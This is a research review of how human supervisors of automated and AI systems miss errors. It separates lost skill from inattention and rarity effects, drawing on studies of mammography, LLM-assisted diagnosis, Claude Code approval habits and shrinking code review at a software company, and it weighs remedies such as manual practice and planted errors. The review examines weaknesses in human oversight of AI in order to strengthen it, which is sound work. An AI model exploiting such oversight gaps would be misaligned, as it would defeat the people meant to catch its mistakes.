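In a later experiment, doing the task by hand improved detection, which could suggest that lost skill was the problem. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) describes how people monitored an automated engine check for three half-hour sessions while also steering and managing fuel. All groups detected few failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine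 check for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. The comparison groups never did. After the automation resumed, both groups that had included a manual period detected significantly more of its failures than before.

But these people had monitored poorly from the start, before they had gone any time without practice, and ten minutes is very little time to rebuild a skill. The manual period may have reminded them to look at the engine display, or shown them that malfunctions were more common than they had assumed. It could also have given them a clearer sense of how the engine behaved, as steering apparently did for Kessel and Wickens's students. In that case, they had never learned the task properly, which is different from losing a skill.

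Research on long watches also suggests that people could detect many of the signals they miss. According to Gawron's review, stimulants, loud noise and the threat of electric shock all improved people's detection of rare signals. None of these teaches people what a signal looks like, so those who improved must already have known.

Supervisors' attention lapses partly because they daydream. Casner, Schooler and their colleagues recorded how often Boeing 747 pilots' minds wandered. If pilots caught every brief error while thinking about the flight and none while their minds were elsewhere, those rates would mean missing 20% of such errors on autopilot and 7% when flying by hand on basic instruments. That gap is smaller than the drop from 70% to below 40% in the engine experiment, where people had two other tasks. The 747 study didn't test whether daydreaming pilots overlooked the autopilot's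 mistakes.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with no automation to trust. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Later experiments traced the effect to two changes. People stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and they need stronger evidence before they report a target. Both changes are reasonable when nearly all the images are empty, and neither involves losing the ability to recognize a tool.

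Some of the misses are hasty responses. When other researchers let participants correct their last answer, the participants caught their own mistakes, so they had apparently seen the target but answered "no" too quickly. A supervisor who has clicked "approve" several hundred times in a row might do the same. Haste is a weaker explanation for misses by a radiologist who takes her time over each image, and rarity affects radiologists too.

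Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe compared how well expert mammogram readers found the same cancers in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that they missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a test where it was common. About three-fifths of the misses in the clinic therefore seem to have come from the setting. Part of the improvement may have come from readers calling back more women, including healthy ones, when they expected many cancers. But they could evidently recognize most of the cancers they had been missing.

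Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that professionally trained screeners also miss rare targets.

People miss extremely rare targets even more often. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty of the 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found those only 27% of the time.

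Inattention may not fully explain that last figure. A player who has seen an item twice in a thousand bags has had little reason to look for it, but also little chance to learn what it looks like from every angle. Mitroff and Biggs mention a distortion of breast tissue that can indicate cancer but appears in fewer than one in 2,000 mammograms. A supervisor might likewise see a particular kind of AI error so rarely that she never becomes good at spotting it, however much she practices the underlying task.

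As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, which makes each one harder to catch, though fewer may get through in total. In 1,000 of Wolfe and colleagues' images, people would miss 35 of 500 tools if half the images contained one, and three of 10 if 1% did.

### Following wrong advice

In the simulator and search experiments, people overlooked something, but supervisors also make mistakes by accepting a wrong answer they are shown. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested this with 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

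The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal.

| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
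| Very experienced (over 15 years on average) | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a big difference, but only when the AI was wrong. The very experienced radiologists overcame about five of the 12 wrong suggestions, compared with two for the inexperienced, a gap of 26 percentage points. Because the top group had only five people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 39 points, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. The moderately experienced radiologists did only slightly better than the inexperienced ones, and that difference could be due to chance.

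When the AI's suggestions were right, all three groups scored within three points of each other. A hospital with a reliable AI system could therefore replace its experts with beginners and see little change in overall accuracy. If 2% of suggestions were wrong and the figures in the table held, the experts would get 81.6% of ratings right and the beginners 78.5%, so overall accuracy would barely reflect the difference in their ability to catch the AI's errors.

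These results partly support both the lost-skill and the inattention explanations. If deskilling reduced an expert to roughly a beginner's level, the share of wrong suggestions she overcomes would fall from 45.5% to 19.8%, a serious loss. But even with her skills intact, she would accept or otherwise misjudge more than half of them. Preserving her skills would prevent the decline but not this larger group of errors.

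The comparison between experts and beginners doesn't test deskilling, because someone who has read mammograms for 15 years may also be more confident about contradicting a machine, and she might keep that confidence after her skill had declined. The experiment also doesn't show how many of the 12 cases radiologists would have rated correctly by themselves, since every image came with a suggestion.

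*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than in real use, and that nobody's treatment depended on the ratings. These features could bias the result in opposite directions, because frequent errors should have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work, while the lack of consequences may have made them less careful.

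An eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues (2026), described in the same review, does measure unaided performance. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases both with and without AI marks. Of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the typical reader found 71% without AI and 39% with it. Readers' eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong. The readers had the same skill both times, so the marks, or the lack of them, must have changed how they searched or what they were willing to report.

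If those figures are roughly right, readers using AI missed 61% of these cancers, about half of which they could have found on their own. The review treats this as an early result because there were few readers and the researchers had included an unusually large number of AI errors. Even so, it is the closest evidence so far on whether doctors find cancers the software leaves unmarked.

In another experiment in the review, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice but told some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. The advice harmed accuracy about equally in both groups. Some automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to any source people respect, as when a junior doctor copies a senior colleague's mistake.

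Teaching doctors about AI doesn't reliably prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half got unaltered recommendations, and the others got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

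Graders gave the first group an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The 73.3% understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of that group's cases came with unaltered advice. If those doctors scored 84.9% on the unaltered cases, they must have averaged about 62% on the others:

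(84.9% + 61.7%) / 2 = 73.3%

The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), called for errors that trained doctors could identify. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether these doctors could have diagnosed the cases alone. It also had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much the training helped. The training may have helped a great deal and still left some doctors following bad advice.

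A follow-up trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that some had the knowledge needed to catch errors. Doctors who saw a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's likely accuracy and a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone. A red light marks a recommendation as likely to be wrong but doesn't provide the right diagnosis, so doctors had to work that out themselves.

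*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals made significantly less accurate decisions when given wrong AI advice than when given none. It also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. The last finding fits the idea that lost skill can make people less attentive because checking takes them more effort.

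Estimates of how much training protects people vary widely. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). If half of the less advanced residents' decisions showed the bias, that ratio would imply about 8% for the more advanced residents. This benefit is far larger than the one Dratsch and colleagues found for very experienced radiologists, but the residents read text descriptions rather than images, and 20 people are too few to make the size of the estimate reliable.

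### How to separate the two causes

These experiments show that inattention and misplaced trust cause many misses among people whose skills are intact. They can't show whether years of working with AI also cause misses by weakening those skills, because they don't follow anyone for that long. The long-term studies in Poland and Norway measured how doctors performed without AI, but didn't record which of the AI's errors they caught.

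One experiment could test for both lost skill and lack of attention. Researchers would randomly assign experienced people to six months of work with or without an AI system, then give everyone two tests using that system's output. In the first, participants would do what looked like normal work, without being told that it contained a few planted errors. In the second, researchers would tell participants that one of four outputs was wrong and ask them to pick it. Because they would have to choose one, their reluctance to object wouldn't affect the result.

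Researchers should give the test with hidden errors first, since participants who have taken the announced test will know that researchers plant errors. They should also divide the errors between the tests at random, so that neither test is harder. In medicine or aviation, they would have to use a simulator or correct each planted error before anyone acted on it.

People who worked with AI should do worse on both tests if they have lost skill, but only on hidden errors if they are inattentive. The table gives made-up results that fit each explanation, assuming that people examine everything in the announced test. Under that assumption, dividing the hidden score by the announced one gives a rough estimate of how often people look closely and speak up in normal work.

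| Group | Announced errors found | Hidden errors caught | Hidden ÷ announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked without AI | 80% | 70% | 0.88 |
| Worked with AI and lost skill | 69% | 60% | 0.88 |
| Worked with AI and became less attentive | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Worked with AI, with equal losses of both kinds | 74% | 60% | 0.81 |

All three groups that worked with AI catch 60% of hidden errors, so the hidden-error test alone couldn't distinguish between them. The announced test alone wouldn't detect the loss of attention.

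The number of participants depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in hidden errors caught, using the conventional 5% threshold for significance. If every error were an independent trial, each group would need about 353 errors:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. But errors given to the same person aren't independent, because a careful person will catch most of hers and a careless one won't. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. With a correlation of 0.1 and 20 errors per person, the researchers would need 2.9 times as many errors:

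1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

353 × 2.9 / 20 ≈ 51.2, or 52 people per group

The experiment would therefore need about 104 people, plus extra to allow for dropouts. This is more than five times the number of doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study, but it is still feasible. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. If it were 0.2, each group would need 85 people.

Giving each person more errors helps less than one might expect and takes a lot of time if errors must stay rare. The table is based on the assumptions that 2% of outputs are wrong and that each output takes two minutes to check.

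| Hidden errors per person | People needed per group | Outputs each person checks | Checking time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99 | 250 | 8 hours |
| 10 | 68 | 500 | 17 hours |
| 20 | 52 | 1,000 | 33 hours |
| 40 | 44 | 2,000 | 67 hours |

The researchers could save time by making a fifth of the outputs wrong. But Wolfe and colleagues' results suggest that people would then search more carefully, and those who had worked with AI might do as well as everyone else.

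With 52 people per group and 20 announced errors each, the experiment would very probably detect a fall from 80% to 69% on the announced test, the result expected in this example if the cause were entirely lost skill. It would have only about an even chance of detecting a fall to 74%, the result expected if lost skill and reduced attention contributed equally. Detecting that smaller fall reliably would take about 112 people per group. With fewer people, researchers might find a significant drop on hidden errors but not on announced ones, and wrongly conclude that nobody had lost any skill.

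People who worked without AI would also be new to the system when the tests began, and they might check it carefully only for that reason. A third group could work without AI for most of the six months and then use it for the last few weeks. They would have had time to start trusting the system but little time to lose their skills.

Lost skill could still look like inattention if it made people check less. Someone who needs ten minutes instead of two to find an error may find it when told that it exists, but skip the check in normal work. The researchers should therefore record how long people take to find announced errors and which hidden errors they looked at. If the group that used AI were equally accurate on announced errors but much slower, part of their apparent inattention would come from fading skill.

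## What has been observed among people who supervise automated systems at work

If reliance on automation weakens oversight, people who supervise automated systems for a living should miss more of the systems' errors over time. To show this, a researcher would have to know which errors a system made over several years and which of them the staff caught. Workplace studies have mostly used information that is easier to collect, such as what staff say about their skills and how much code they review.

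### An accounting firm that lost its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Some of its accountants kept track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars, which lose value every year. Companies there often calculate this loss differently for their accounts and for tax. Accountants have to record the difference each year, because a mismatch that builds up over several years is hard to trace.

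In 2008, the firm introduced a program that did nearly all of this work. Accountants entered each asset's cost and chose a method, and the program produced a report that looked just like the official tax form. It worked so well that the tax agency almost stopped asking questions. Although the accountants were legally responsible for the reports, they began to submit them without checking. When the agency did ask about something, one accountant pasted in the program's suggested answer. The program also provided explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them.

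In 2015, managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that couldn't handle fixed assets automatically, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. Some months later, the tax agency and clients started asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two calculations, because the old program had always done it and the accountants hadn't known it needed doing. The firm had to call in consultants from the company that made the old program to find and correct the problem.

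Nothing had revealed the accountants' loss of skill while the program was running. The firm had assigned one accountant to keep up with the rules and teach the others. It encouraged the others to attend outside training but did not require it, and it never assessed their skills. The assigned accountant left soon after the firm decided to drop the program. The team leader told the researchers that nobody had recognized the danger, because everything was fine as long as they had the program.

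Not all the accountants who struggled had lost a skill. One had years of experience with fixed assets before the program arrived, but two others joined at about the same time as the program and never learned the finer points, so part of their problem was that they had never acquired the skill.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the program's reliability made the accountants complacent, so they stopped following what it did, and their skills then faded. If that is right, inattention and lost skill can be two stages of the same process. But the researchers inferred this sequence from the interviews, so the case illustrates the theory without testing it.

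The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss themselves. They described it from memory, and nobody had tested their skills before or after. But the researchers came across the problem while studying automation more generally, so they didn't choose the firm because it fit their theory.

The case is good evidence that people can become unable to do a task that software has done for them, and that they can fail to notice when something is missing from their own work. It doesn't show that people at the firm missed the software's errors, because the software apparently made very few. They would probably have missed an error, since they had stopped checking, but the lack of checking did the firm little harm for seven years.

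Rinta-Kahila and colleagues compare the case with aviation and cite research on the crash of Air France flight 447. According to that research, relying on cockpit automation may leave pilots less aware of what is happening and less able to respond in a crisis. An accident can show whether a crew failed to notice a problem or, like the 747 pilots in the simulator, noticed it and had trouble afterwards. But it can't show whether more practice would have prevented the failure, because nobody can know how the same crew would have flown with it.

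### What Anthropic's staff said about judging code

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of it, so most were still supervising Claude. One estimated that at least 70% of the job had shifted from writing new code to reviewing and revising code.

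Several described losing the knowledge they need to judge code. One pointed out that a programmer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of code and documentation unrelated to the bug, and learns how the system works in the process. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the programmer learns less. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks the AI how to use it, and can no longer answer colleagues' questions from memory. In both cases, people are failing to learn new things rather than forgetting what they already knew.

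Staff also described errors that take experience to recognize. A security engineer said Claude once proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way," like something a talented junior engineer might suggest. A senior engineer mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they credited to years of programming without it.

Others disagreed. One said that Claude still made them think problems through and had helped them learn faster. Another said they had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. A third objected that worrying about getting rusty assumes that programming will go back to the way it was before AI. That is a good answer to people who worry about losing the ability to write code by hand, but it doesn't address the worry about supervision, because people may still need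 to judge code they no longer have to write.

The interviews don't show who is right, because Anthropic didn't test anyone's ability to find errors. The accountants didn't realize how much skill they had lost until they no longer had their program, so programmers who feel as sharp as ever may be mistaken. Those who feel rusty may also be wrong. Anthropic says its engineers were divided but doesn't report how many held each view.

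Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded, and people with strong opinions may have replied sooner. The answers weren't anonymous, and everyone worked for the company that makes Claude, so they were probably less willing to criticize it. Their worries are therefore somewhat more credible than their praise. The survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, also relies on self-reports.

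In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when AI agents take part in particular job tasks. About a fifth concerned workers losing skills or the ability to oversee the agent. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of a sample covering all kinds of risk, giving an average of 4.03 out of 5. These ratings reflect what workers find plausible and are not evidence that it has happened.

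### How people approve and interrupt agents

Usage records suggest that people are supervising each step less. Anthropic compared how its staff used Claude Code, its coding agent, in February and August 2025. The longest run of actions the agent took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. People gave input 4.1 times per session, down from 6.2, even though the tasks had become harder.

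Anthropic later published data on how its customers use the agent. New users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Blockchain News reports that the figure passes 40% by the time users have completed 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* suggests that experienced users have stopped checking every action and instead step in when something looks unusual.

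That would be a sensible way to supervise, but interruptions could also increase without people noticing more errors. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing permission, while someone who has turned off permission requests has to interrupt it. People may also interrupt to add information or because they have changed their minds. To show that experienced users are better at catching errors, Anthropic would have to know how often the agent was wrong when users interrupted it, and how often users let it continue when it was wrong.

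The rise in automatic approval is also hard to interpret. When Anthropic published these data, Claude Code asked permission for every action unless the user changed the settings. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic acknowledges that some users may just be setting the product to their preferences as they get to know it. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who soon stop using the agent.

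Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that approving can become a habit. But careful users would also approve most requests if most were safe. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and two users each approve 97%, refusing 30. A careful user might refuse all 20 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones, while a user who refused 30 at random would stop fewer than one harmful request on average.

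Anthropic also claims that its automatic mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. If so, users give up little protection when they stop approving actions themselves. But Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the result doesn't show whether the same users were once better at reviewing.

### More code and less human review

The most detailed records come from a software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 of its developers between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program. A colleague normally reviews it before the developer merges it into the shared code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the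 company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |
| Developers merged it | 91% | 85% |

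The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment as before. If reviewers had read the extra changes as closely as before, they would probably have commented on more of them, although a reviewer can also approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding no problems.

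The fall in human review matters even if every reviewer stayed as skilled and careful as before. If faults are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed changes, a fall in coverage from 89% to 68% cuts the share of faults that people catch by about a quarter. The loss would be smaller if the company mainly exempted safer changes from human review.

Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient toward AI-authored code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. People were about as likely to review the AI-authored pull requests as the others. After the goal was announced, the AI-authored ones drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion.

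Review has also become less common in some open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI involvement, a share that stayed steady. Review rates for these changes and AI-written ones typically differed by 8.1 percentage points, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor had submitted.

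The decline was much larger for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators," presumably people who run many agents at once. People reviewed about half of these contributors' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by the end. Among projects that were active throughout, the share fell only to about 40%, so part of the drop came from a shift in which projects were included. The researchers treat review as a measure of attention and didn't count how many faults the reviewers caught.

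### Why steady reverts don't show that reviewers catch as much

He and his colleagues also checked whether the company's code had become worse. A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, often because it caused a problem. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests after AI use spread. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, but this is a poor measure of quality because the share would be very high at a company whose reviewers approved everything.

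A fault leads to a revert only if it gets past review, someone discovers it later, and the developers decide to undo the change instead of fixing it. The revert rate can therefore stay the same while reviewers become much worse at catching faults. The table gives made-up figures for 1,000 pull requests.

| Situation | Faulty changes | Reviewers catch | Get through | Developers later revert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
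| At the start | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| The code has fewer faults, but reviewers catch a smaller share | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Reviewers catch fewer faults, and developers discover or revert fewer of the rest | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

In both later situations, reviewers catch 20% of faulty changes instead of 60%, but the revert rate stays at 2%. To tell these situations apart, the company would need to know how many faulty changes reviewers had received. It could add changes with known faults to a test queue and count how many the reviewers caught. He and colleagues worked from the company's records, which don't show how many faulty changes reviewers had received.

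AI review could also hide a decline in human review. If the AI tools caught the faults that people now miss, the code could be as good as before even though people caught far fewer errors. The company might accept that, but it would then depend on the tools to find errors that its staff no longer look for.

The share of pull requests that are reverts can also fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimated that reverts per developer increased 1.4-fold with AI use, while all pull requests increased 1.8-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold. The records don't show whether developers used the time they saved to fix old bugs or were repairing faults in new AI-written code.

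To look for faults in the new code, He and colleagues checked what developers did in the week after merging a pull request. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the company's code if the merged change was AI-authored. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier overall. This is some reassurance that AI-written code didn't need many quick repairs. However, the check didn't count fixes by other developers or show whether a fix concerned the code the developer had just merged.

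He and his colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out other problems, such as faults that never led to a revert or code that is harder to maintain. AI-authored pull requests increased fastest after November 2025, and the study ended the following April, so faults that take a year to cause trouble would not yet have appeared.

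## Whether practice, training and design can preserve the ability to find errors

If the software company's reviewers are catching a smaller share of faults than they used to, the company may be able to reverse the decline, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Regular work without AI should help people who have lost skill, while people who have stopped looking closely need a reason to expect mistakes. The best-tested remedies come from simulators and airport security, and mostly improve attention.

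### Regular work without the AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI, or rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. This should keep people able to judge the AI's output and prevent a situation where nobody left in the organization understands the work, which is roughly what happened at the accounting firm. They don't test this recommendation.

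Indirect evidence on whether practice preserves skill is mixed. Airline pilots who had practiced recently flew more precisely by hand, and the Japanese doctors, who worked both with and without AI, showed no decline. But the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they also did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. If AI caused the fall, that much practice wasn't enough to prevent it, perhaps because inattentive practice doesn't help.

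What people practice matters too. The 747 pilots who had rehearsed puzzling instrument readings at their airlines did no better in the simulator than those who hadn't, possibly because airline training repeats a few familiar failures. A supervisor who practices only routine cases may likewise stay skilled only at work that the AI seldom gets wrong.

Tatel and Ackerman's meta-analysis gives a rough idea of how often people need to practice. At its average rate of decline, someone would lose about 0.24 standard deviations of accuracy between quarterly refreshers and about 0.96 between annual ones. Experienced professionals probably lose less, but annual refreshers still look too infrequent for any skill that fades at close to the average rate.

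Practicing on real cases also means giving up the AI's help. If doctors switched off GI Genius for 100 of every 1,000 patients, and the device helped as much as it did in the Italian trial, they would find an adenoma or cancer in about 13 fewer people. Practicing on a simulator or recorded cases avoids this harm, but the hospital has to pay for the time doctors spend away from patients.

A much shorter return to manual work can improve attention. In the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitored better after checking the engine by hand for ten of the 90 minutes. Giving the manual period only to people who monitored poorly also worked, so an employer might not have to interrupt everyone. But to identify those people, the employer would have to know which failures they missed. The experiment ended after about 40 more minutes of monitoring, so it doesn't show how soon people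 would need another manual period.

### Experiencing the system's mistakes in training

People who supervise AI systems are usually told that the systems can make mistakes. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether experiencing mistakes helps. They had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and later excluded one student. An automatic aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

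All the students first learned to find and fix faults by hand, and all were told that the aid might fail. For half of them, the aid then missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected. For the others, the aid worked perfectly throughout training.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to sound an alarm for the tenth. About two of the 11 students who had experienced missed alarms overlooked this fault (18%), compared with about eight of the ten who had only heard a warning (80%). The groups were small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The students who had experienced misses had also checked the system more often while no alarm was sounding, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

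The advantage had nearly disappeared by the next missed alarm, when 22% of the students without that experience overlooked the fault. They had apparently learned from a single failure during the test what the others had learned in training. The training therefore helped mainly by letting people make their first mistake where it did no harm.

However, it didn't protect them against wrong advice. At the end of the test, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair. Wrong repairs were about equally common in both groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students experienced false diagnoses in training instead of missed alarms. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. People seem to lose trust only in the function that failed. If so, lawyers who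 have seen an AI system invent court cases may start checking every citation but still not look for missing clauses.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulation to test whether experiencing a false diagnosis protects people against another one. All 88 participants were students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. With only 11 errors across both groups, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The benefit seemed to last, since students who had worked with the aid for two hours were no more likely to follow its wrong advice than those who had worked with it for half an hour.

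Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice had looked at all the information they needed to tell that it was wrong. Four of those five seem to have looked without taking in what they saw. A rule that made supervisors open the evidence before approving an output would not have prevented these five errors, and software that records what reviewers click on would not have revealed the problem.

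These results qualify the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Warnings alone did little, but experiencing the right kind of failure made errors less common, though it didn't eliminate them. All the students had learned the task within the previous few days, so the experiments don't show whether this training would help someone whose skill had faded.

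Such training can also make people too suspicious. In the 2010 experiment, students who saw an early failure trusted the aid less, and their trust never fully caught up with the other group's before the final failure. A supervisor trained this way may start to reject good advice from an AI system that is more accurate than she is. Her employer should count her objections to correct outputs as well as the errors she catches.

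### Planting errors in everyday work

Many airports give screeners ongoing practice with threat image projection, software that adds a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of between 1% and 4% of real passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and immediately learns whether the threat was a planted image. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the method makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get.

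Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had undergraduates look for a letter T among shapes like an L. In their first experiment, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained one, and gave feedback after each, participants found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms did not increase, so participants had become better at finding the letter, not just more willing to report it. In a later experiment with two target letters, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The benefit appears to come less from the feedback than from making targets seem more common.

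But the improvement didn't extend to targets that the researchers never planted. When participants were looking for both T and O and all the planted targets were the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking showed that participants looked sooner at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often but didn't examine more of the display, which may explain the result.

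An employer can plant only the kinds of AI error it already knows about. It can add new kinds as people discover them, and in the two-letter experiment, planting helped people find a target somewhat even when that target made up only a fifth of those planted. But planted errors may not help people catch mistakes that nobody has anticipated, and new versions of an AI system may make new kinds of mistakes.

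The experiment also made targets far more common than they are in airports, using extra displays that raised the share containing a target from 10% to 25%. But real bombs are so rare that planting a threat in even 3% of bags makes threats vastly more common than they would otherwise be. The laboratory results therefore don't show how large the benefit is at an airport.

Simpler measures have done less well. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which people still missed rare targets after being shown which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, or being made to wait before answering. Asking people to pick the item that looked most like the target did eliminate the problem, but it required them to flag something in every display. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, people began missing rare targets again. Forcing supervisors to slow down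 may therefore achieve little if they still expect to find nothing.

Planted errors can also show how well people detect errors. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more planted threats also did better in the covert tests. Staff found the item in 79% of those tests. If an average screener found 79%, one who scored a standard deviation above average on planted threats would find about 85%.

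Screeners found planted threats more often than real ones, so their scores on planted threats overstate how often they catch real ones. The scores also rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues also cite research in which screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic. Reviewers of AI output might similarly get better at spotting planted errors without catching more real ones.

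The X-ray machines in the airport study didn't detect explosives automatically, so the screeners searched the bags themselves rather than supervising a machine. Airports can also use planted threats with automatic detection. The Federal Aviation Administration evaluated them on the CTX 5000, a baggage scanner that detects explosives automatically.

Comparing screeners with even moderate reliability takes about 100 planted images. Screeners at this airport saw 345 on average every six months, because they look at thousands of bags. A reviewer who checks 30 AI outputs a day, with planted errors in 3% of them, would need about five months to see 100. A reviewer who checks five long documents a day would need nearly three years at the same rate. Planted errors can still keep the second reviewer alert, but they are a slow way to find out whether she is losing skill.

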